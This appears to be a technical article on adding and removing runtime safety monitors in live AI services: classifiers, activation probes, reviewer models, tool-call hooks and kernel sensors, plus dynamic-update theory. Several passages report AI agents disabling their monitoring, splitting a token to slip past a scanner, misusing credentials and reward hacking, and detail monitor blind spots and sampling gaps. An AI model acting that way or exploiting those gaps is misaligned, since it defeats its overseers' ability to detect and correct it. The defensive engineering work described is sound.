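# Adding and removing runtime monitors in running AI systems while keeping the record of incidents

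## Monitors, live updates and what an investigator needs

A runtime monitor watches a software system while it runs and records what happens, raises an alert or blocks an action. Companies that offer AI models over the internet use monitors to catch harmful requests and leaked data. They also monitor agents, which are AI systems that use software tools on their own to carry out a task, to catch actions outside that task. These companies often discover while the service is busy that they need a new monitor. Sometimes they find that an existing monitor does more harm than good and must be removed.

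*Hot deployment* means putting new code, rules or model weights into a running system without restarting it. *Withdrawal* means removing a monitor or patch from a running system. A *safety patch* is a change to a model, its instructions or its surrounding software that is meant to stop a known harmful behaviour. Patches and monitors overlap when a monitor can block behaviour.

Engineers often add or remove monitors after an incident, when someone still has to work out what went wrong. The investigator needs the *incident context*, which is everything required to reconstruct what the system saw, what it did and what it was running at the time. Part of that context is in the memory of the programs the engineers are about to change.

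Research on changing programs while they run, known as *dynamic software updating*, goes back to the 1980s. Researchers have mostly tested their methods on web servers, databases and operating systems, so the results apply to AI services only by analogy unless someone has repeated the measurements on an AI system.

### The parts of an AI service

A request to a hosted language model first reaches a gateway, or request router, which *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025) describes as the dispatcher that sends each request to a suitable machine. The gateway sits in front of many server copies. Each copy holds all of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and can answer requests on its own.

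Each server copy runs software called an inference server. vLLM, an open-source inference server, splits the work among several processes, according to its *Architecture Overview*. An API server receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An engine core decides which requests run next. Each graphics processor (GPU) has its own worker process, which loads weights and does the arithmetic. A copy spread over four GPUs therefore runs as six processes.

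A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. To avoid processing that text again at every step, the server stores intermediate results in a *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values"), normally in GPU memory. The text and the weights fully determine the cache, so a server that still has the text can rebuild it, but this takes time.

An agent needs more software around the model. The *harness* is the program that builds a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out any tool call the model returns, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for the company's coding agent and notes that the prompt for each new message includes the earlier messages and tool calls. Tools usually act in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the agent can run code and edit files. The most important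 log for an agent is the *transcript*, the ordered record of the model's inputs, reasoning, outputs and tool calls.

A monitor can watch any of these parts. It might be a fixed rule about network addresses or a second language model that reads the first one's output. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers* also counts measurements of accuracy and response time as monitoring, and gives the example of a medical system that stops recommending diagnoses when its confidence falls below 85%. It warns that monitors add complexity and new points of failure, and that false alarms can do more damage than the problem the monitor guards against. These risks are the usual reason for making monitors removable.

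### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical example, a company hosts a coding agent on a service with 200 server copies. One customer has asked the agent to move a payment application to a new database, and the agent is six hours into the task. In the second hour, it opened a configuration file and read the password for a test database, as the task required. Now the company's engineers learn from a different customer that agents on the service sometimes use a credential (a password, key or access token) they found for one purpose to enter an unrelated system.

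No monitor on the service detects this. The engineers want one that records each credential an agent reads and blocks any attempt to use it outside the task. They want it active on all 200 copies, preferably without killing the six-hour task.

The durations are realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* advertises sessions that run autonomously for hours. According to conference notes published by AI Engineer (2026), giving an unattended agent access to secrets throughout a ten-hour run makes any unsafe behaviour more serious.

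### What a restart costs

The simplest way to install the monitor would be to shut the whole system down first and restart it afterwards. Gupta, Jalote and Barua (1996), in *A formal framework for on-line software version change*, objected that this leaves users without service, sometimes for an unacceptable time. Operators of large services reduce the disruption by restarting a few copies at a time, but on an AI service even that has measurable drawbacks.

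Cao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LUMEN*, ran eight copies of a 14-billion-parameter model and made one fail. Under the usual recovery method, the failed copy reloads the model while the other copies rerun its interrupted requests from scratch. With this method, response times took 83.3 seconds to return to normal. Interrupted requests waited 12.5 seconds on average for their first token, compared with 1.3 seconds for the rest and 0.83 seconds when nothing failed. The team's system stores spare copies of the KV cache on other machines and runs a small stand-in model during the reload, which cut the recovery to 29.9 seconds.

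Those failures were sudden. In a planned restart, the gateway can stop sending new requests to a copy and let the current ones finish first, so users don't lose the KV cache. But capacity still drops while the copy is down, and that seems to matter more. In a simulation with four copies of a larger model, Cao and colleagues found that only 2.7% of requests in the affected period had been running on the failed copy, yet the average wait for a first token rose from 1.16 to 4.69 seconds across all requests. With a quarter of the copies down, the wait grew about fourfold at every size they simulated, from 4 copies to 64. If that holds for 200 copies, restarting 50 at once would be very noticeable. On the eight-copy system, a single failure made little difference at lower load, so it helps to restart copies during a quiet hour.

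Restarting a chat service interrupts it for seconds or minutes, but restarting a long-running agent can lose the whole task. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) calls restarts "expensive and frustrating for users" and notes that agents may be at any point in their work when an update arrives. The company instead ran old and new versions side by side and shifted traffic over gradually. This works well for a new feature, but it delays a safety fix most for the agents with the longest tasks, because they stay on the old version longest. The agent in the hypothetical case might finish its work without the credential monitor ever watching it.

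How much a restart destroys depends on where the system keeps its state. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design of the company's hosted agents in which the harness, the session log and the sandbox shared one container (a package of software that runs as a unit). When the container failed, the session was lost. The later design keeps the log outside the container, so a new harness can fetch it and resume from the last recorded event. A new sandbox is built from a standard recipe, which can restore the tools and the code repository, but presumably not a half-finished test run or a temporary file that nobody saved.

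Manipulated context may be the evidence an investigator needs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that it may exist only briefly, before or during execution, and may be gone after the incident. For example, a web page with hidden instructions can enter the prompt, steer the agent and then drop out when the harness shortens the prompt to save space. The warning is based on the judgement of 23 specialists, not on a count of lost traces. It is consistent with Anthropic's report that messages removed when a prompt is shortened can be recovered only if something has stored them.

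Stopping is still the better choice in some situations. If an agent is using a stolen password now, a monitor that will be ready in an hour is too late, and stopping the agent is worth losing six hours of work. Stopping also makes sense when an attacker may control the harness or the logs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide its activity, which would make a new monitor that relies on those logs unreliable too. Stopping is also better when agents have already broken into outside systems, as OpenAI's did at the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026. And when every task lasts only a few seconds, hot deployment may not be worth its risks.

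However, stopping an agent and restarting it are separate decisions. Engineers can often freeze an agent with its memory intact, which stops the harm and preserves the evidence.

### The running program as a pair

Dynamic software updating starts from a simple model. A running program is a pair (*s*, *c*), where *s* is its state (everything it currently holds in memory) and *c* is its code. An update replaces both:

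(*s*, *c*) → (*T*(*s*), *c*′)

Here *c*′ is the new code and *T* is the *state transformer*, a function that converts the old version's data into the form the new version requires. Suppose the old harness keeps a list of open sessions by name, and the new one requires a name and a start time for each. *T* has to supply the start times, and if the old program never stored them, *T* must read them from a log or use a default.

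The switch happens at an *update point*, a moment in execution when it is safe to change versions. *Dynamic Software Updating in Java* (2025) lists finding such a moment and preserving the earlier state among the field's known difficulties. Neither arises in an ordinary update, which stops the program and restarts it.

*A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (2015) defines the model more precisely, treating the whole run as a "hybrid execution" in which part of a run of the old program is followed by part of a run of the new one. A mapping takes the old program's internal state and current step and returns an internal state and step of the new program, which determines where the new code resumes. The mapping does not change the outside world, and input and output that have already occurred stay part of the history.

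In an AI service, the weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the settings belong with *c*, because they determine what happens next from a given state. The transcript so far, the KV cache and the harness's variables belong with *s*. The point about past output clearly applies to an agent, because an update at hour six can change what the harness holds in memory but can't unsend an email or take back a password the agent has already shared.

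A monitor adds a third part. Many monitors judge an event in the light of earlier ones, and what they keep for this purpose is the *monitor state*, *m*. A monitored program is then a triple (*s*, *c*, *m*), and deploying a monitor looks like this:

(*s*, *c*) → (*T*(*s*), *c*′, *m*₀)

The new code *c*′ includes the monitor's code. *T* often changes nothing, since the rest of the program can carry on as before. The hard part is *m*₀, the monitor's starting state. In the hypothetical case, *m* is the set of credentials that the agent has read. If the engineers start the monitor with an empty set at hour six, the set won't include the password the agent read at hour two. When the agent uses that password on an unrelated system at hour seven, the monitor finds no match and wrongly lets the call through, even though its code is working as written. A monitor that judges each event on its own doesn't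 have this problem, because its *m* is always empty.

Withdrawal runs the other way, from (*s*, *c*′, *m*) back to (*s*, *c*), and *m* disappears unless someone has saved it.

Folding *m* into *s* and keeping the pair would work equally well mathematically. Keeping *m* separate is useful in practice because the agent doesn't need *m* to do its job, so an update can accidentally wipe *m* and still pass every test of whether the agent works.

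### Four kinds of incident context

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, conclude that to find the cause of an agent's failure, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Someone about to change a live system will find it more useful to sort much the same material into four kinds, by where it is stored and what could erase it.

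The most familiar record is the transcript of what the model saw and did, including text that came in from web pages, files and tools. Ezell and colleagues want complete inputs because an investigator may have to rerun the incident. They also want the model's written reasoning, with the caveat that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output. In the hypothetical case, the transcript shows the password entering the prompt in hour two and every command the agent issued afterwards.

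An investigator also needs the monitors' state and verdicts. Ezell and colleagues include the outputs of classifiers and other guardrails in the logs they ask for, and Pustozerova and colleagues add that guard and judge models can have their own state, memory and context. Verdicts are hard to interpret without that state. If the log shows no alert at hour seven, the monitor may have judged the call harmless, started with an empty set, or not been running. Monitor state is probably also the easiest of the four to lose, since it often exists only in the memory of one process and nothing else in the service depends on it.

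An investigator also has to know which versions and settings were in force. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact model and system version, along with run-time details such as the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words). Hot deployment makes this harder because, while the credential monitor spreads across 200 server copies, two consecutive requests from the same agent can reach copies with different rules. An investigator can tell which rules applied to a request only if each log entry has a *version stamp*, a record of the exact model, monitor and settings in force for that entry. A note in the release diary that the monitor went live at three o'clock isn't enough.

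Finally, an investigator needs to know the state of the surrounding machines, including the files in the sandbox, the programs still running there, the open network connections and the permissions attached to each credential. Ezell and colleagues ask developers to keep details of a tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, because some of this never appears in the agent's own logs. For instance, the transcript may record that the agent ran a script, while the script's later activity appears only on the machine where it ran. Investigators need timestamps to combine the two records, and Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the difficulties of reporting on systems spread over many computers. A combined log may show the agent using the password before reading it only because two clocks disagree.

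## Where a monitor attaches to an AI service

Engineers can attach a monitor to an AI service in several places, from the gateway at the front to the operating system beneath the agent's tools. The place determines what the monitor can observe and how much of its memory is lost when someone removes it. It also determines whether engineers can add the monitor while the system is running (hot deployment), which in most of these places requires a connection built beforehand.

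### Classifiers at the gateway

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. An input classifier reads the prompt, and an output classifier reads the answer. Both usually run as separate services that the gateway calls over the network, which makes them easy to change. Engineers start the new classifier, send it a few test requests and edit the gateway's routing rules so that live traffic passes through it. To remove it, they restore the old rule and let the checks in progress finish. The inference servers keep running throughout, and so does the gateway if it can reload its rules. The gateway also needs a setting for when the classifier doesn't reply. *Fail-open* lets the traffic through, and *fail-closed* stops it.

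An input classifier can run while the model starts on the same prompt, so users notice it only if it finishes after the model's first token is ready. Output classifiers are harder to add because most services stream the answer. The gateway can hold the whole answer until the check is finished, or the classifier can score the text as it grows and cut it off when the score gets too high. Anthropic used the second approach in its 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* and reported that its input and output classifiers together added 23.7% to computation.

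Gateway classifiers usually store nothing between requests. But each new prompt from an agent repeats the earlier messages, so a classifier attached in hour six of a run could still find a password that appeared in hour two, unless the harness has since shortened the prompt. The gateway handles only traffic to and from the model. If the agent starts a script in its sandbox and the script connects to another machine, that traffic never reaches the classifier.

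### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier's rule is in its weights, so a new rule requires labelled examples and another training run. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that instead receive a written policy in each request, along with the content to judge. The model reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict.

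Adding a rule then means editing a text file. In the hypothetical case, the engineers could add a paragraph forbidding an agent to use a credential outside the task it read the credential for, and the classifier would apply the paragraph from the next request. They could withdraw the rule by deleting the paragraph. OpenAI has changed one of its own monitors in a similar way. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that after two OpenAI agents disabled monitoring during ordinary engineering work, the company gave the model that reviews its coding agents' actions specific instructions to block such attempts.

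This convenience has drawbacks. A model that writes out its reasoning is slower than a small classifier, and OpenAI acknowledged at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate. It suggested using small, fast classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should read. An edit to the policy can also change verdicts on content its author wasn't thinking about, and no compiler checks the text for errors. Because the weights stay the same when the policy changes, a version stamp has to identify the policy text as well as the model, or an investigator couldn't tell from it that anything had changed.

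### Activation probes inside the inference server

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind calculates

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer, *w* is a list of learned weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. If *h* has 5,000 entries, the probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token. A 14-billion-parameter model of the ordinary kind needs roughly 14 billion. The added delay is therefore tiny, and the probe can raise an alarm before the model has finished the sentence that would start a harmful action.

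The weights of such a probe fit in a very small file, so replacing one probe with another is simple if the server already exposes the activations the new probe reads. Engineers can then swap *w* and *b* between two tokens. Otherwise, they have to change the server's code. Inference servers often record their GPU operations in advance as a fixed sequence to save time, and adding an operation means recording the sequence again. That usually requires restarting the worker process, which throws away the KV cache. A team that expects to need probes later can avoid this by exposing the activations of a few layers from the start.

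Some probes score each token separately and keep no state. Others keep a running average or maximum for each conversation. Both kinds miss text that the server processed before they were attached, because the KV cache holds keys and values calculated from the activations, but not the activations themselves. A probe attached at hour six can score text from hour two only if the server processes that text again.

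Only the model's operator can install a probe, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't add its own. A probe also depends on the exact weights its developers trained it on, so a model update can make it unreliable without producing an error.

How much probes add to text-based monitoring is still disputed. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (collecting a reward without doing the intended task). Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect this signal in real time. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* reasonably objects that finding something readable inside a model doesn't show that it improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour. For hot deployment, the comparison should include the work needed to access the activations as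 well as the probe's accuracy.

### Reviewer models that read transcripts

A reviewer model is a language model that reads another model's transcript and looks for misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that a reviewer model could catch reward hacking, partly because the models it watched often stated their plans in their reasoning. A year later, OpenAI was using the method on its own coding agents. A reviewer built with GPT-5.4 Thinking read the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and passed suspicious cases to people (Tarre, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, 2026).

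This kind of monitor is probably the easiest in this section to hot-deploy. It reads a copy of the log, so engineers can start, replace or stop it without touching the agent. It also works well when started late. In the hypothetical case, a reviewer that begins at hour six can find the password by reading the transcript from the beginning. Its monitor state is mostly its notes and a record of how far it has read, and a new reviewer can recreate both if the transcript survives.

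A reviewer that works from the log doesn't delay the agent, but it can't stop actions that have already happened. If it reviews only at the end of a session, a ten-hour task runs for ten hours before it is checked. AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI planned to move towards blocking high-risk actions before they run. An agent would then have to wait for the reviewer's verdict. That makes the reviewer more useful but harder to remove, because without it a waiting agent will either hang or proceed unchecked.

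### Hooks on tool calls

The harness carries out an agent's tool calls, so it is a natural place to block them. A hook is a function that the harness runs just before each call. It receives the tool's name and arguments, and sometimes the transcript. It then returns a decision to allow the call, refuse it or ask a person.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which a separate agent makes that decision. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without asking anyone, and the reviewing agent judges only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the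 other three.

The delay therefore affected about 7% of actions, and a person had to answer three requests instead of 720. The team cautions that these ratios depend on the task and the sandbox settings. The ratios also can't be used to tell how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

Whether a new hook requires a restart depends on when the harness reads its settings. Codex, for example, reads exceptions to its default limits from a configuration file and separate rules files. A harness that rereads such files before every tool call applies a new hook from the next call. One that reads them only at start-up has to restart, but this disrupts little if the session log is stored elsewhere, as in Anthropic's later design for hosted agents. A fixed rule adds perhaps a few milliseconds to a call, while a reviewing model can add seconds.

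A hook that judges one call at a time is easy to replace but also easy to get around. OpenAI has described a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, so the model split the token into two fragments. A hook that stored the first attempt would have had a better chance of recognising the second. But that hook would then have monitor state, like the credential list in the hypothetical case. Monitor state is normally kept in the harness's memory, and replacing the hook carelessly erases it.

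Hooks share the gateway's blindness to what a script does after it starts.

### Sensors in the operating system

To watch the script itself, engineers need a sensor below the harness. A program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, *eBPF* lets administrators load small programs into the running kernel. They used it for networking and security long before AI agents existed, and it is the most mature hot-deployment mechanism for monitoring agents.

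Suppose the engineers want to record which processes open the configuration file that contains the password, and to stop those processes from connecting to unapproved addresses. They write two short programs, usually in a restricted form of C, and compile them to eBPF's instruction set. A loader program has the kernel create a *map*, a table that both eBPF programs and ordinary software can read and write. Here, the map will hold the list of processes that have opened the file. The loader then submits the two programs to the kernel.

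Before the kernel runs them, its verifier works through the possible paths in each program and rejects the program if any path could read memory outside the permitted bounds, use a value that hasn't been set, or run forever. It also restricts which kernel functions the program can call. If a program fails, the loader receives an error and the kernel never runs it. This check protects the kernel from crashes, but it doesn't test whether the monitoring rule is sensible, so a program that blocks every network connection on the machine can pass.

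Once a program passes, the kernel usually translates it into machine code. The loader then attaches it to a point in the kernel, such as where the kernel decides whether a process may open a file, and the program runs each time the kernel reaches that point. A program normally only observes at tracing points, but it can refuse the operation at the kernel's security hooks. The agent doesn't have to restart. The sensor also covers processes that were already running, but it has no record of files they opened before it was attached.

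The kernel represents each attachment as an object called a *link*. At some attachment points, including several for network traffic, the loader can replace the program behind a link in a single step, so every event triggers either the old program or the new one. The loader can also name the program it expects to replace, and the kernel refuses the swap if a different one is attached. This helps when two engineers are making changes at the same time.

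Links at tracing points and most security hooks don't support this swap. At these points, engineers can attach the new program before removing the old one, so that both run for a moment. The log may then contain some events twice. If the sensor blocks operations, an operation goes through during the overlap only if both programs allow it.

A map can stay in the kernel after the program that wrote it is removed. The kernel keeps a map as long as a loaded program uses it, a process has it open, or an administrator has *pinned* it, which means giving it a name in a special file system. If the map is pinned, the engineers can remove the sensor and the list of processes stays in the kernel. An investigator can read the list, and a new version of the sensor can continue from it if the table layout is the same. If the layout has changed, the engineers need a state transformer. In the notation used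 earlier, pinning preserves *m* when the engineers remove the monitor's code from *c*′, but not through a reboot, because the special file system exists only in memory.

If the loader holds the only reference to a link and then crashes, the kernel removes the attachment, and the machine keeps running without the sensor. Pinning the link prevents this.

Kernel events can show that a process opened a file but not why the agent wanted it. AgentSight, a tool that Zheng, Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses eBPF to help connect an agent's actions to its reasons. It captures the messages between an agent and its language model before encryption or after decryption, records kernel events over the same period, and matches the two streams. A second language model helps to analyse the result. The team reported an overhead below 3% and didn't have to change the agents' code. In their tests, AgentSight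 detected a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads. These results suggest that kernel sensors can observe AI agents with little overhead, but the evidence for replacing such sensors in the middle of a long agent task still comes from eBPF's use with other software.

The type of sandbox also affects where to put a sensor. Containers share their host machine's kernel, so one sensor there can cover all of them. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a sensor outside it misses most of what happens inside. Engineers can load the sensor inside the virtual machine instead, but an agent that gains administrator rights there may be able to remove it.

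### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI combines several of these monitors in its system for internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes four layers, numbered 0 to 3, and a human response. The layers that cost less to run determine which traffic the more expensive ones examine.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI set them to catch as many risks as possible and accepts more false alarms as a result. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the same post, it does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

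The random sample works well for repeated misconduct but badly for a single event. If the probes miss a behaviour in *n* separate transcripts, and OpenAI samples each transcript independently, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That chance is 5% for one transcript, just over 50% for 14, and 90% for 45. The reviewer still has to recognise the problem.

Internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which OpenAI trains its most advanced models by rewarding them, skip the probes and go straight to layer 1. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag too much of this traffic to save much work.

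Layer 1 is a reviewer model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use with the same context the agent had when it acted. For the frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free space in its context. Condensing removes material that a later review would need. Turns can also be long, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

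If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over at layer 2. It can read transcripts from before and after the monitored agent condensed its context, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents that may need someone to intervene and for behaviour that mainly deserves further research.

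At layer 3, which applies to sensitive workloads, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and earlier incidents. Operating-system sensors become useful at this layer. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person. For workloads without layer 3, the layer 2 security investigator can alert a person directly.

Where paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones can pause the workload automatically. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Most other traffic has paging only during working hours, because false alarms are too frequent for round-the-clock paging everywhere. Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, even though the reviewer reads all of it, so the Codex monitoring is much better for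 finding out what happened than for stopping it.

#### Coverage

The system grew quickly after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack began in cybersecurity evaluations. Diario TI notes that OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, OpenAI's most capable model line at the time, it extended the requirement to all use with tools.

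Diario TI reports that by October the system covered every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool environment for models at least as capable as Astra. It also covered all internal Codex traffic and most work with models that OpenAI ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

A version of the system monitors outside customers' use of tools with models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold. It can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. Diario TI reports that it covers tool requests made through OpenAI's Responses API but not the older Chat Completions API. The monitor may have less context when OpenAI has promised not to keep a customer's data.

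The company's coverage figures deserve some caution. AiNews reported that less than 0.1% of agent activity was unmonitored in March. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that tested the system in the summer, found that the unreviewed share of Codex traffic might have been far larger, partly because of when the reviewer ran. They tested the version from before the expansion, and OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the problems.

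Most of the evidence that the present system works also comes from OpenAI. In a replay of the July incident, the system raised an early alert. In a live case in September, the monitors took no more than 15 minutes to flag a training run that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This shows that the layers can work together under real conditions, but one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

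#### Cost and changes

In August OpenAI estimated the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Monitoring a workload that occupies 1,000 GPUs would therefore take about 200 more. OpenAI said the figure varies substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and didn't disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, so the company's total cost is unknown.

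OpenAI can probably change some layers much more easily than others. Reviewers and investigators work from records and run asynchronously, so training doesn't wait for their verdicts, and the company can replace one without stopping the training run. OpenAI also keeps them separate from training because a model that loses reward when its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. When a monitor flags a training sample, the company keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged.

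Engineers who switch a monitor to a cheaper model and keep the old prompt may miss more cases without any visible fault. According to Diario TI, OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two sister models, Terra and Luna. Part of the advantage came from a prompt that OpenAI had tuned for Sol.

Replacing a monitor can also invalidate comparisons over time. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one way the company measures how well its models behave. If the number of flags falls in the week of a replacement, the new monitor may be the cause.

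### Probes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on probes for production use. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares the two and finds the same basic design, in which probes screen the traffic and a language model examines what they flag. OpenAI's layers follow this pattern too, but its internal system is meant to detect a model that misbehaves on its own, whereas the Anthropic and Google DeepMind systems are meant to detect users who misuse one. The comparison notes that neither paper addresses models that learn to evade a probe during reinforcement learning.

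Anthropic's probes read activations from all layers of the model and classify the prompt and answer together, while Google DeepMind's probes read a single middle layer and classify only the input. Google DeepMind's design looks easier to add to a running service, because the inference server has to expose only one layer and the probe can finish before the model starts its answer. Anthropic's design needs more preparation in the server but can catch a harmless-looking prompt that leads to a harmful answer.

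Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's results are hard to compare because they cover different risks. Anthropic focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its system did well against people hired to break it. Google DeepMind focused on offensive hacking, which is harder to distinguish from legitimate security work. Known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a safeguard) succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried.

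Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with running its full classifier on every exchange. The combination refused 0.05% of production traffic. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs were much longer than their training examples, and the team had to develop new designs. A probe attached to an agent six hours into a task could have the same problem, since the context may be longer than any of the probe's training examples.

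### The attachment points compared

The table lists monitors from easiest to hardest to hot-deploy. The order is a judgement based on how the parts work, since the published accounts don't compare how long such changes take.

| Attachment point | Adding or replacing it in a running system | Delay | Lost on detachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model | Start another reader of the log; no restart | None, unless the agent waits for a verdict | Notes and unfinished investigations; a new reviewer can rebuild them from the transcript |
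| Policy-reading classifier | Edit the policy text; no restart | Often seconds | The policy itself, if nobody kept a copy |
| Gateway classifier | Change a routing rule; no restart if the gateway can reload its rules | Usually short | Little beyond verdicts that nobody logged |
| Operating-system sensor | Load it into the running kernel; no restart | Usually microseconds per event | Any map that nobody pinned or copied |
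| Tool-call hook | Change the settings; the harness restarts if it reads them only at start-up | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, seconds for a model | The memory of earlier calls, including credentials the agent has read |
| Activation probe | Swap the probe's weights if the server exposes the layer; otherwise restart the worker | Negligible | Running scores; recovering them means processing the text again |

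## Choosing a safe moment to switch versions

A gateway can send traffic to a new classifier within seconds, and the Linux kernel can swap some eBPF programs in a single step. Neither mechanism tests whether it is a good moment to switch, and a request may have had one check but not the next. Researchers have proposed several rules for when to switch. Stricter rules generally prevent more errors but make engineers wait longer, and on an AI service a long wait can leave an agent unmonitored.

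### What counts as a valid update

Under a widely used definition from Gupta and colleagues, an update is valid if, after the switch, the running program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached from a fresh start. In the earlier notation, the program continues from (*T*(*s*), *c*′) and must eventually reach a state that *c*′ can also reach from its own initial state. From then on, it behaves as a freshly started copy could have behaved.

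They also showed that validity is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly determine whether a switch is valid for every combination of old program, new program, state transformer and moment. The reason is closely related to Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop.

No procedure can decide, for every update, whether the updated program will reach a state that a fresh copy of the new version could reach, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. Given any program *Q* that needs no input, we can write a new version *c*′ with a variable *x* that starts at 0. While *x* is 0, *c*′ waits. If *x* is 1, *c*′ runs *Q*, which has no access to *x*. If *Q* stops, *c*′ erases *Q*'s working memory, sets *x* to 0 and waits. Nothing in *c*′ sets *x* to 1, so a fresh copy always waits.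 But if the old version kept *x* at 1 and the update carries that value over, the updated program runs *Q*, and unless *Q* stops, it never reaches a state that a fresh copy could reach.

Engineers can prove that a particular update is valid, and Gupta and colleagues gave conditions that guarantee validity for programs in a procedural language. A tool that enforces such conditions will refuse some harmless updates. Jalili Kordkandi (2017) argues in *Towards Change Validation in Dynamic System Updating Frameworks* that the developer knows best how two versions are related and should mark the places where an update is unsafe. A separate program checks those marks before the update starts. Marking code by hand is slow and error-prone, so the thesis also presents an analyser that finds some of the unsafe places automatically.

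The definition also gives some odd results. *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates* (Hayden, Magill and colleagues, 2012) uses the example of the file server vsftpd, which began limiting connections from a single host in version 1.1.2. Suppose a host is already over the limit when engineers install that version. If its connections stay open indefinitely, the server never reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. The update is then invalid, even though users want to keep their connections, while an update that cut off every user would be valid. A new limit on how many credentials an agent may hold would raise the same problem for agents that already hold too many.

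Their alternative is to write down specific properties that users should observe across the update, for example that a value stored before the switch is still there afterwards. They checked such properties on updates to Redis, a widely used data store, and to some smaller programs. The checks found errors in the state transformers, including some the team hadn't planted, and took about four times as long as checking a single version. For the credential monitor, engineers could require that the agent's work survives the switch and that the monitor blocks a forbidden use afterwards, and they can test both without solving the general problem.

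### Functions that are still running

The simplest timing rule is never to replace a function that is executing. This covers every function on the *call stack*, the list of functions that have started and not yet returned. In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues illustrate the rule with a small web server. Its old `parse` function calls `escape` with one argument, but the new `escape` needs two. If the switch happens just as `parse` begins, the old `parse` calls the new `escape` with an argument missing. The rule forbids this switch because it would replace `parse` while `parse` is still running.

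Waiting until none of the changed functions is running doesn't prevent a subtler error in the same server. The old version counts each request in `parse`, and the new version counts it later, in `get_file`. If the switch happens after `parse` finishes but before `get_file` starts, the server counts the request twice. Moving a security check from a later function to an earlier one creates the opposite problem, because a request caught in between skips the check.

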